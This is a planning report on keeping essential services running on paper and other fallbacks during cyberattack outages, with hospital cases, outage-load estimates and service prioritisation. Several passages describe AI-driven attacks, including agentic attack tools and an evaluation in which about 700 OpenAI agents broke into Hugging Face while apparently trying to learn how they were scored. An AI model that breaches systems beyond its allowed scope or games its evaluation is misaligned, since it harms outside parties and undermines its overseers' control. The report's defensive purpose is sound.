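# Analog fallback capacity: keeping essential services running when cyberattacks take computers down

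## What a fallback is and how a ransomware outage unfolds

A fallback is the way an institution delivers a service after its normal computer systems have failed or been switched off. Analog fallbacks need no networked computer, such as a nurse writing doses on a paper chart or a water operator turning a valve by hand. A fallback can also be a spare digital copy of the records or an arrangement to send people elsewhere. Institutions have long kept fallbacks for power cuts and broken servers. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or locks systems so that attackers can demand payment, strains them much more because one attack can disable most of an institution's computers on the same day and keep them out of use for weeks. AI tools now help attackers work faster.

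Monadnock Community Hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, has been running on fallbacks since November 2026. It has 25 beds and is a critical access hospital, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Network trouble began on the afternoon of Sunday, November 8. By Monday the phones and the internet were down and ambulance crews were taking patients elsewhere. DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026) reports that the hospital was partly open two days later. The emergency department was still treating patients who didn't come by ambulance. Emergency surgery, minor procedures and doctors' appointments continued, while major elective operations and elective laboratory and radiology work stopped. The laboratory gave priority to urgent tests and patients already in the hospital.

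The hospital has revised its forecast more than once. In the first week it said the outage could last until November 18. The phones came back on November 15, but little else did (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down*). The next target, November 30, also passed. By December 2, the hospital had restored "several internal programs" and would no longer give a date (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*). Hicks (2026), in *THE HOSPITAL IS OPEN. THE COMPUTERS AREN'T*, a personal newsletter and so a weaker source, reports that on December 4, almost four weeks into the outage, the hospital's website still listed ambulance diversion and no outpatient laboratory or radiology service.

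Diversion means sending patients or customers to another provider because the usual one cannot serve them. In this outage, most of the burden seems to have fallen on Cheshire Medical Center in nearby Keene, even though its own computers were not the problem. In the first days, Cheshire kept accepting ambulances but asked crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could. On December 3, EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reported that Cheshire was asking crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was medically appropriate and safe.

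Monadnock has called the outage a "cyber incident" and has not said that ransomware was the cause. Federal law enforcement is investigating. The hospital did not answer when DysruptionHub asked whether it had taken its own systems offline as a precaution. The case is therefore good evidence of how a long outage looks to patients and neighbors, but official guidance and a few better-documented attacks are more useful for understanding what happens inside the network.

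### The stages of an outage

A ransomware attack begins when an intruder gets into the network, often with a stolen password or by tricking an employee. The *#StopRansomware Guide*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI and the National Security Agency, lists both among the common ways in. The intruder may not be the person who later demands money, since some criminals specialize in getting access and selling it.

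The intruder then spreads, usually without staff noticing. CISA's checklist for victims, *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, lists signs of this stage: new administrator accounts, remote-control software that nobody in the institution installed, large outbound data transfers, and changes that damage backups. The damage to backups matters most for fallback planning, because an institution that has lost its backups will be on paper for much longer. The attackers can also threaten to publish the data they copied, and good backups don't remove that threat.

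The attackers then encrypt files, which stop opening, and leave a note demanding payment. For many employees this is the first sign of trouble, although some victims catch the intruder earlier. Signature Healthcare, which runs Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts, said in April 2026 that it had acted on "suspicious activity within a portion of our network," according to The Record's *Massachusetts hospital turning ambulances away after cyberattack*.

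Ransomware victims do much of the shutting down themselves. CISA advises them to disconnect affected machines at once and, if several parts of the network look affected, to take the whole network down at the switches that connect the computers, because there may be no time to unplug machines one by one. This cuts off healthy computers along with infected ones. CISA also advises coordinating the shutdown by phone, since intruders may be reading the institution's messages. If they see the response coming, they may release the ransomware everywhere before the network goes down.

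Ardent Health Services, a Tennessee company that owned 30 hospitals, discovered ransomware on Thanksgiving 2023. It shut down its own network, and its hospitals in New Mexico then sent emergency patients elsewhere and rescheduled some surgery, the Albuquerque Journal reported. AnMed, a health system in South Carolina, took down its patient portal and other systems after an attack on July 26, 2026, and at first closed 83 of its sites. In August, JPS Health Network in Fort Worth, Texas, took four days to disclose that it had taken its systems offline itself.

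For a planner, this means that the fallback starts when a manager decides to shut the systems down, perhaps at two in the morning and with a few minutes' notice. A good fallback also helps to contain the attack, because a manager who knows that the wards can cope on paper can disconnect the network immediately instead of waiting for more information while the malware spreads.

Next, incident responders, the specialists who investigate a break-in and help restore systems, copy the disks and memory of some affected machines. They also search for hidden ways back in, such as a forged account that works from outside or a program planted inside. During the search, CISA suggests disabling remote access, single sign-on (one login for many programs) and other internet-facing services, so even employees with uninfected laptops may have nothing to log in to.

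Rebuilding means wiping machines and setting them up again from standard copies, closing the hole the intruder used, and resetting passwords. CISA recommends working from a list, made before any attack, of the systems that matter most for health, safety and revenue, and the systems they depend on. Even a high-priority pharmacy program can't be used until the login service behind it works.

In the last stage, reconnection, staff restore data from backups that were offline during the attack and join machines to a clean network, taking care not to let an infected one back in. Because they do this piece by piece, an outage rarely ends on a single day. Hughes (2026), in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*, reported that ten of AnMed's sites, several of them outpatient imaging centers, were still shut ten days after the attack. Once the system is restored, someone still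 has to type the paper records into it, a job known as back-entry.

Paying the ransom shortens the outage less than one might expect. At best, it buys a working key, which decrypts the data but does not find the planted account or change the stolen passwords. A cautious institution will still want to investigate and rebuild before it trusts the decrypted machines. The US guide, in a passage that the accountants' professional bodies AICPA & CIMA reprint, warns that paying does not ensure that victims will get their data decrypted, that their systems will be safe from further compromise, or that the attackers will not leak what they took. An institution that plans to pay therefore still needs a fallback for the days or weeks afterward.

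### Office IT and operational technology

The stages above apply mainly to office information technology (IT), the computers that store and move information such as patient records, email, payroll and billing. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines. A water utility uses IT to send bills and OT to keep up the pressure in its mains.

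IT and OT failures call for different fallbacks. When IT fails, people lose information and need to have it in some other form. An OT failure takes away control of a machine, so someone who understands the machine has to operate it by hand on site. Mistakes on paper forms can be serious but can usually be found and corrected, whereas a mistake with a pump or a breaker can do physical damage within seconds.

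An attack on IT can also stop physical work without reaching the OT. Managers may halt a plant because they fear the malware will spread to the OT, or because they can make the product but cannot tell who ordered it. Hospitals are harder to divide into IT and OT, since a scanner may still take good pictures while the network that carries them to the radiologist is down.

### Five kinds of fallback

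Most fallbacks belong to one of five kinds, and an institution in trouble generally uses several at once.

| Kind | Everyday example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Analog working | A café takes cash and writes orders on a pad | People who know the routine, printed forms, a float of change |
| Isolated equipment | A water plant unplugs its pump controller from the office network and keeps pumping | A controller that runs alone, a known place to cut the link, staff on site to watch it |
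| Offline digital copy | A clinic opens last night's appointment list on a laptop that stays off the network | A recent copy, a clean machine, someone whose job is to refresh the copy |
| Diversion | A pharmacy sends a customer to the one across town | A willing neighbor with room to spare, transport, a way to pass on information |
| Postponing the work | A garage rebooks an oil change | A list of who is waiting, a way to reach them, someone able to judge who cannot wait |

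Most people use "fallback" to mean analog working, which hospitals call "downtime procedures." "It's basically moving to paper-based systems," one interviewee told The Boston Globe (2026) during the Brockton outage. Analog working is flexible but slow. An institution that relies on it should expect to run in degraded mode, meaning at a planned lower volume, speed or quality than normal.

Isolation is attractive for equipment that can work alone, because it can keep running at close to full speed. When isolation fails, the cause is often a forgotten connection, such as a license check or a clock signal that comes over the office network. The only sure way to find such a connection is to unplug the network cable on a quiet day and see what stops working.

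An offline copy starts going out of date as soon as it is made. Last night's medication list is much better than none, but it will not show a dose changed this morning. Planners should also be careful about relying on a system because it survived someone else's outage. At Monadnock, patients could still see their health information through the online portal while the hospital's phones were barely working. At AnMed, the portal was among the systems that went down, though clinicians kept limited access to records.

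Diversion sends patients to nearby hospitals, which have to find the staff to treat them. When Brockton turned ambulances away, one nearby hospital increased its staffing and another activated its surge plans. Diversion works best when the surrounding hospitals are unaffected, but an attack can reach several hospitals at once if they share an owner or supplier. During the Ardent attack, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Emergency rooms in at least 3 states diverting patients after ransomware attack*, hospitals in Oklahoma, New Mexico and Texas were affected together. A hospital that planned to send patients to a sister hospital would have been sending them to one that was also affected. Hospitals may also lose track of the patients they divert; a spokeswoman for the New Mexico hospitals said there was no way to gauge how many they had diverted.

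An oil change can easily wait, but postponing medical care can be harder, even when it is called "elective", which often means only that doctors can schedule the treatment in advance. Brockton canceled chemotherapy infusions while scheduled surgery continued, which would probably surprise an outsider. Which services stop seems to depend on the systems they need as well as their urgency. Postponed appointments also create a backlog that staff must clear on top of their normal work.

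### Having a fallback on file and being able to use it

All five kinds can exist on paper and still fail in an outage. Much downtime planning relies on phones, so that wards can call the laboratory, schedulers can call patients, and managers can call each other when email is unsafe. Monadnock's phones went down along with its internet and stayed down for most of a week, while the hospital was promising to contact patients about canceled operations. Where phones run over the same network as the computers, a plan that depends on calling people also needs radios, mobile phones or runners. Copies of the plan and the list of numbers to call need to be kept off the network.

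An institution can have all its fallback supplies in stock and still lose much of its capacity. *Slothful Sabotage* (Raphel, 2024), an article for emergency physicians, sorts a hospital's capacity into space, staff, supplies and systems. An ordinary disaster brings a rush of patients who use up beds and stock. A computer outage typically brings the affected hospital no extra patients and leaves its beds and supplies intact, but everyone works more slowly because doctors cannot see histories or allergies and departments cannot easily reach one another. Stocking paper forms does little to solve that. Reserve capacity does help. It consists of the staff, equipment, supplies and skills that an institution keeps ready for a fallback and does not need on a normal day. An inventory is most likely to miss the skills. For example, a nurse who trained after her hospital gave up paper charts may never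 have filled one in.

Fallbacks also become harder to sustain over time. Raphel argues that hospitals need both an immediate plan and an extended one, and Monadnock's slipping dates show why. Staff can put up with almost any improvised arrangement for a weekend. By the fourth week, the hospital has used a month's worth of forms, patients whose care was postponed have begun to need it urgently, and the neighboring hospital that took the ambulances in November is asking crews to go elsewhere.

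## Estimating how many outages to plan for, and how long they will last

Cheshire Medical Center could take Monadnock's ambulances in November because its own computers were working. A planner who is counting on a neighbor, or on outside specialists, needs some idea of how many other institutions will be in trouble in the same weeks. That depends on how often outages start and how long they last:

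Institutions on fallback at once = new outages per week × average length in weeks

Suppose, for illustration, that cyberattacks force 10 institutions in a country onto fallbacks every week, and the average outage lasts 3 weeks. About 30 institutions are then on fallback at any moment, made up of 10 from this week and 10 from each of the previous two. If twice as many outages start each week and each lasts twice as long, about 20 × 6 = 120 institutions are on fallback at once. Together, two changes that each look manageable quadruple the load on neighbors, suppliers and repair staff.

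The formula applies Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961 for queues in general. It gives a long-run average and works best when the weekly number is fairly steady. After a sudden jump in that number, the count would take time to build up, about six weeks to reach 120 in the example.

Planners can't safely copy the expected number or length of outages from an old plan. On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

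### What AI had changed by December 2026

The main change is that attackers now work faster and at greater volume, using agentic attack tools, in which an AI model plans and carries out steps of a break-in with little human direction. These tools let them go after more organizations and try more ways into each one. In its November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA has not published a count, and according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way.

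Canadian officials described cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. An intruder who starts at midnight could therefore have administrator rights well before the day shift arrives. If only the IT director can order a shutdown and is asleep at the time, the order may come too late to save the backups. A plan that assumes days of warning needs changing, and the easiest change is probably to let someone on the night shift disconnect the network.

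The British evidence on what the tools can do is more reassuring. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on November 24, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency also judged that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to," according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using old weaknesses such as forgotten passwords and missing login checks. The tools also produce a lot of conspicuous network activity that watchful defenders can spot, although later versions may be harder to detect. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

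The FBI warns that one of these tools, ARTEX, lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once. The two agencies can both be right if beginners can now do what competent criminals could already do. More people could then carry out attacks, but the attacks would be no more sophisticated than before. For a planner, that would mean more outages of a familiar kind, mostly at institutions that never fixed basic security problems. Small hospitals and town governments without security staff would be particularly at risk.

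Google's investigators saw much the same in their clients' networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 30, 2026) covers break-ins since late August in which AI agents did real parts of the work. *AI Attacks on OT*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, summarizes Google's assessment that attackers' use of AI tools is at an early stage, unsophisticated, broad and noisy, but also successful.

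All this concerns tools that criminals already have, but the best AI models can do more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168 and in as little as 5 hours 18 minutes. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

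The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC cautions against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization today. But in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the post that accompanied the results, the NCSC asked organizations to reassess their risk. It expects models that anyone can download to reach similar skill during 2027, so an estimate made this winter needs to be reviewed within the year.

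Attacks can also start without a criminal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In smaller incidents over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

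Small institutions often assume they face little risk, but they can be attacked even if they have nothing worth stealing. Some attackers don't consider what a victim can pay, and the Hugging Face agents were not seeking money. An institution hit this way may get no ransom note and have nobody to negotiate with and no key to buy, so its fallback would have to last until staff had rebuilt everything themselves.

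### How much break-ins rose

The best figures on volume come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, which ran in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported large increases in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. These are the firms that gave a comparison for incidents or serious cases:

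| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
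| Sophos | Flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

The median increase among these eleven firms is about two-thirds. This is a rough figure because the baselines differ and every firm in the table sells help to people who have been hacked. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents stayed level, and he was wary of the claim that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders. His qualification matters most for fallback planning, because an outage that puts a hospital on paper is presumably a severe incident.

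Some firms counted requests for help, and these rose faster. Wiz, a cloud security company, saw three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers. Requests are a weaker guide to the number of attacks because a victim that one firm turns away will call another, and both may count it. Some callers also had no break-in. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes customers rushing in late October to find out whether newly discovered flaws affected them, and a security team that spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which did not work.

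October may also have been an unusual month. On November 3, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Perhaps it had caught up with events, or it was measuring something different. An AI-assisted attack that relies on a stolen password adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks but not to the number of exploited flaws.

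The statistics on software flaws partly fit the cautious reading. Researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The average flaw is therefore no more likely to be exploited, but the same share of a larger total gives attackers about 1,400 flaws to use, up from fewer than 700 in 2025. The 2026 number could still rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit flaws found in October.

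### How many attacks stop a service

The survey does not separate attacks that stopped a service from attacks that only exposed or stole something, and nobody seems to have published that split for the autumn's attacks. The best-known cases include both kinds. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, and the Pentagon's breach exposed sensitive data on 3 million people. Greig also lists attacks after which the Agriculture Department and the Treasury's financial-crimes unit took systems offline and the federal bankruptcy courts had an outage, but does not establish that AI played a part in each case. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, also took systems offline in November after an attack in which the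 prime minister said the attackers used AI.

Some services stopped without any break-in. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. This was a sensible precaution, but for someone trying to renew a permit, it had the same effect as an attack. An estimate based only on successful attacks will miss such closures, which may become more common as AI finds more flaws in widely used software.

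In Britain, only a small share of reported cyberattacks are serious. In the year to August 31, 2026, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). That is one report in 23, or about three nationally significant incidents every two weeks. Planners can't read the 80 as an outage count, because a nationally significant incident doesn't necessarily stop a service, and an attack that closes a clinic may never be classed as nationally significant. The count also doesn't cover October or later.

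The share of attacks that disrupt services is better measured for ransomware in US health care. Hannah Neprash and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care Delivery Organizations*, collected 374 attacks from 2016 to 2021 and found that 166 of them, or 44%, disrupted care. The true share may be higher, since the researchers relied on victims' disclosures and press reports, and a small clinic can easily close for two days without making the news. The figure also comes from a period when criminals mostly locked files. The share may be lower when more of them only copy data and threaten to publish it, because that leaves the service running.

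A planner can use a low and a high estimate. The low estimate assumes that outages have not risen, as Rapid7's severe cases suggest. The high estimate assumes that they have risen as fast as break-ins, by about two-thirds. In the illustration, this gives 10 to 17 new outages a week and 30 to about 50 institutions on fallback at once, if outages last as long as before.

### How long outages last

Published figures on how long disruptions last look inconsistent. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware gangs for victims, put the average disruption among its clients at 24 days in the second quarter of 2022. In a 2025 Sophos survey of 3,400 IT managers whose organizations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year, 53% said they had fully recovered within a week, and 18% needed more than a month.

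Part of the difference comes from which victims are counted, since those who hire a negotiator are likely to be in worse trouble than most. The two results are also closer than they look, because a few very long outages pull up the average. As a rough illustration, if Sophos's fastest group took half a week, the slowest group eight weeks, and everyone else two and a half weeks, the average would be about 2.4 weeks, or 17 days, even though most victims recovered within seven days.

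The formula needs that average. A planner who uses the typical outage of one week instead will estimate that 10 institutions are on fallback at once, when the real number is nearer 24. Under the same assumptions, the 18% of victims that recover most slowly make up almost 60% of the institutions on fallback on any given day. Most of the institutions asking for help at any moment will be weeks into their outage, with tired staff and used-up supplies.

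An institution should base its own supplies and staff rosters on the slowest recoveries rather than the average. If nearly one victim in five needs more than a month to recover, a fallback with enough forms and overtime money for two weeks has a fair chance of running out. In one of the longer cases, Ireland's health service was hit by ransomware in May 2021 and had a working key from the attackers within a week, but still needed about four months to bring nearly all its systems back.

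The length of an outage also depends on when it counts as over. Monadnock's could count as over when the phones came back, when the ambulances returned, or when the hospital caught up on postponed operations. For estimating how many institutions will be on fallback at once, the useful end point is the day an institution stops needing help from its neighbors. For estimating staffing, it is the day staff finish entering the paper records into the computers.

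All these figures predate autumn 2026. AI could shorten outages if it helps specialists search disks faster, and security firms are already trying this. It could also lengthen them, most likely because of the shortage of specialists.

### When the incident responders are full

On October 29, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away several victims, including an American company that a ransomware gang was extorting. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters the firm had rejected as many victims that day as it had from January to June. Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, said the surge was causing "an acute capacity crunch" across the industry, and one of its managers told Sabin that even its subcontractors could take no more work.

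The growing number of victims is only part of the reason, because each case also takes more work. Investigations that one consultant used to handle now take teams of five to 20 people, according to the same manager. Sophos saw a smaller increase in work per case, with billable hours up 23% from October 2025 and no change in its incident count. The industry can therefore run out of people even if the number of attacks does not rise.

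A shortage of responders lengthens outages because a hospital can't safely reconnect until they have checked whether the attacker still has access. Without them, the hospital has to either wait or risk reconnecting. If the attacker still has access, they may be able to lock everything again, and the outage would start over.

The wait for responders can grow quickly. Suppose responders in the illustrative country can start on 12 new cases a week. They can keep up with 10 outages a week, but with 20, the waiting list grows by eight victims a week and reaches 32 after four weeks. The next victim then waits 32 ÷ 12, or about 2.7 weeks, before anyone starts work, which turns a 3-week outage into one of nearly 6 weeks. A doubling of attacks can therefore produce the doubled outage length in the 120 figure within about a month, without any other cause.

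The waiting list also lasts longer than the surge. If attacks fall back to 10 a week, the list shrinks by only two cases a week and takes 16 weeks to clear. An organization attacked in spring could still wait for help because of a surge the previous autumn.

In practice, the supply of responders can grow, and it varies between firms. Firms move staff from other projects, as Palo Alto Networks is doing, and some victims rebuild with their own technicians. Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in cases, and nobody has yet published figures showing that outages grew longer in October. But a firm that is full will probably serve its existing clients first. GuidePoint's fivefold rise was in calls from regular customers, and Sygnia had no capacity for new business. An institution with no contract should therefore plan to wait until existing clients have been served. One with a contract should check whether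 it guarantees a start time or only provides a number to call.

Victims who pay the ransom may still have to wait, even for the decryption key. The American company that Sygnia turned away gave in and tried to pay, but Segal said the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

### When outages start together

The formula treats outages as separate events that occur at a fairly even rate, but sometimes one cause stops hundreds of institutions on the same morning.

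On June 27, 2017, attackers hid malicious software, later known as NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It spread by itself through each company's network, and through multinational firms to offices far from Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but paying could not bring the files back. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, while staff booked and moved cargo largely by hand.

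NotPetya also disrupted the work of people whose own computers were not infected. Nuance, which typed up doctors' dictation for American hospitals, lost that service, so the hospitals had to find another way to get notes into patients' records. A hospital checking its list of suppliers in 2017 would have found Nuance but not M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax program.

CrowdStrike, a security company, caused the best-known simultaneous outage by accident. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to its protective software crashed customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already reached about 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. More than 97% were working again within a week. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than rivals hit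 by the same fault.

CrowdStrike's customers knew within hours what was wrong and that nobody was hiding in their networks, so they could repair and reconnect without an investigation. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their systems. A simultaneous attack with a hidden intruder would last longer than either, because every victim would need the same specialists at once. Institutions can also share a risk in less visible ways. In 2024, Romanian hospitals found that many of them depended on one patient-record system.

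A shared supplier adds a lump to the sum:

Institutions on fallback at the peak = ordinary outages × average length + customers of the failed supplier

Suppose that, in the country with 30 institutions on fallback, a software supplier with 40 customers goes down for two weeks. The number on fallback jumps to 70 overnight. If this happens once a year, it adds only about 1.5 to the yearly average (40 customers × 2 weeks ÷ 52), so it barely changes a plan based on averages. A region that keeps only enough reserve for the average will be short by dozens of institutions when the supplier goes down. The outage may also last longer if it comes in a month when responders are fully booked.

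For a single institution, sharing a supplier with its neighbors can matter more than the general rise in attacks. If 30 of 6,000 hospitals are on fallback at any moment, scattered at random, a hospital that relies on three neighbors has about a 1.5% chance of finding at least one of them down when it needs help. With 120 on fallback, the chance is about 6%, and diverting patients to them is still a reasonable plan. But if the three neighbors use the same record system as the hospital, and that system has failed, the chance is close to 100%. Asking the neighbors which suppliers they use takes an afternoon and may improve the estimate more than any national statistic.

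Planners may know the date of the next simultaneous disruption in advance. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

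This doesn't justify adding attacks to this winter's estimate, but it does mean that many institutions may have to update or replace the same kinds of systems in the same months, with help from the same suppliers and technicians. Old equipment that can't support the new standards, such as a pump controller or a medical scanner, may have to be taken off the network, perhaps at short notice if someone else finds the weaknesses and publishes them. Listing that equipment now would help institutions prepare.

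## Choosing which services must continue and what will replace the computers

Few institutions can do all their normal work by hand for a month, and in a bad month their neighbors and incident responders may have no room to help. They have to decide in advance what to keep going. A planner can work through the decision in six steps:

1. List the services.
2. Work out how long each can stop before someone comes to serious harm.
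3. Set a minimum service level for each, meaning the least amount of the service that must continue during an outage to prevent serious harm.
4. Trace everything the service depends on.
5. Choose a kind of fallback.
6. Count the people and supplies the fallback needs.

The last step often sends the planner back to the third, because the people turn out not to exist.

### Listing services and their time limits

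The list should name things people receive, such as test results or wage payments, rather than computer systems. The NCSC took this approach in guidance published in July 2026. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written down how to recover*, the NCSC uses the term "minimum viable operations" for the smallest set of functions that keeps an organization delivering to its customers, and it wants the people who run the business to choose them. An IT department ranking its own systems might well put email first because everyone uses it. But a hospital can't operate safely for long without some way to match donated blood to patients, even though the program that does this may have only a handful of users.

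Heaton, a consultant who advises smaller firms, suggests asking what staff would do on the third day without the order system, and doesn't accept "restore from backup" as an answer. He thinks most firms that try this find that two functions matter enormously and the rest can wait a fortnight. This is one consultant's impression, and a hospital or a town government will have more functions that can't wait.

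To set the time limit, the planner should ask who would be harmed first, and when, instead of considering the average customer, because most people can wait a week for almost anything. The harm also depends on the date. CAF Bank, a British bank for charities, took its online banking down on July 24, 2026, because of a flaw in another company's software, and it was still down five days later. Some charities could not run their payroll. An outage of the same length early in the month would probably have done much less damage.

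The first steps might produce something like this for a hospital laboratory. The figures are invented, and a real laboratory would agree on its own with its doctors.

| Service | Time before serious harm | Minimum service level | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent test results | Under an hour | All of them, 300 a day | Handwritten results that staff phone through or carry |
| Routine test results | One to several weeks | Only those a doctor asks to move up | Postponement, or another laboratory |
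| Ordering chemicals for the machines | Until the shelf is empty | Enough for the urgent tests | Phone orders to the supplier |
| Paying staff | Until the next payday | Everyone gets roughly the right amount | The bank repeats last month's payments |
| Billing | Until cash runs low | None at first | Paper notes for billing later |

### The limits British banks must set

British banks must follow a version of these steps. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, makes banks, larger insurers, payment companies and some others identify their "important business services", meaning those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each one, the firm must set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it can accept, measured in time and in any other useful way. Banks and insurers also answer to a second regulator,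 the Prudential Regulation Authority, according to *UK Operational Resilience rules* by Blythe, Phythian-Adams and colleagues.

Planners outside banking can also use the FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements*. Under these rules, a firm should treat each service separately, so "payments" is too broad if it covers both cash withdrawals and payroll. The firm must allow for peak demand when it sets a limit, and review its list of services and its limits at least once a year. It must also be able to stay within each limit during a "severe but plausible" disruption.

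Each firm chooses its own number of hours. According to FIN's *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024), the regulator found that firms had chosen a wide range of limits and could not always justify them. Some had left services off the list because customers could get them from a competitor. The FCA told firms not to exclude a service on one factor alone, which seems right, since a competitor that uses the same software supplier may be down at the same time.

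The FCA checks compliance largely through self-assessments, which each firm writes for its board every year. These cover the weaknesses the firm has found and the scenarios it has tested, according to a member guide from the Investment Association (2022), a trade body. The FCA reviews these documents and raises gaps with individual firms. Firms must also tell the FCA if they fail to stay within a limit. SureCloud, which sells compliance software, reports that new incident-reporting rules will take effect in March 2027.

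Passing this review does not show that a bank would meet its limits in a ransomware attack. In *Operational resilience* (2026), the FCA says that firms had done a significant amount of work by the deadline of March 31, 2025, but accepts that many would find it "a complex challenge" to stay within their limits in a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. The FCA considers attacks like those on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 plausible, so the rule is meant to cover them. A bank's limit, whether published or private, is therefore better evidence of its target than of its ability to meet it.

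### Setting the minimum service level

A minimum service level needs a number, such as "300 urgent laboratory results a day, each within an hour," because a manager can't plan staffing around "keep the laboratory open."

Sometimes the best choice is to stop a service until the computers are repaired. The FCA advises firms to resume a degraded service only when the benefits outweigh those of staying closed until the repair is complete. Staying closed makes sense for a bank that has only yesterday's balances, because it might pay out money that customers have already spent. It makes less sense for an emergency department, whose patients get sicker while it is closed. Planners have to compare the harm from a poor service with the harm from none for each department, because the answer can differ even within the same building.

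Hospitals seem to be behind banks here. *Reimagining Cyber Resilience* (Mehta, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a student project at Columbia University, drew on interviews with 20 experts in defense, finance and health care. It concluded that most healthcare organizations don't have a firm idea of which systems are critical or how long care stays safe without them. It suggests that a hospital put one senior person in charge of questions such as how long surgery or medication can be delayed before a patient comes to harm. Twenty interviews across three industries can't establish what most hospitals know, but a hospital could easily find out whether it can answer those questions.

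Mehta and colleagues also point out that what is critical changes over time, and that postponed work can become urgent within weeks. The minimum service level should therefore have scheduled reviews, perhaps weekly during an outage.

### Finding the hidden dependencies

A hidden dependency is something a service needs that nobody thinks of as part of it. Finding these dependencies is the step that deserves the most care, because missing one can stop a fallback completely, while a mistake in a time limit leaves it somewhat too small.

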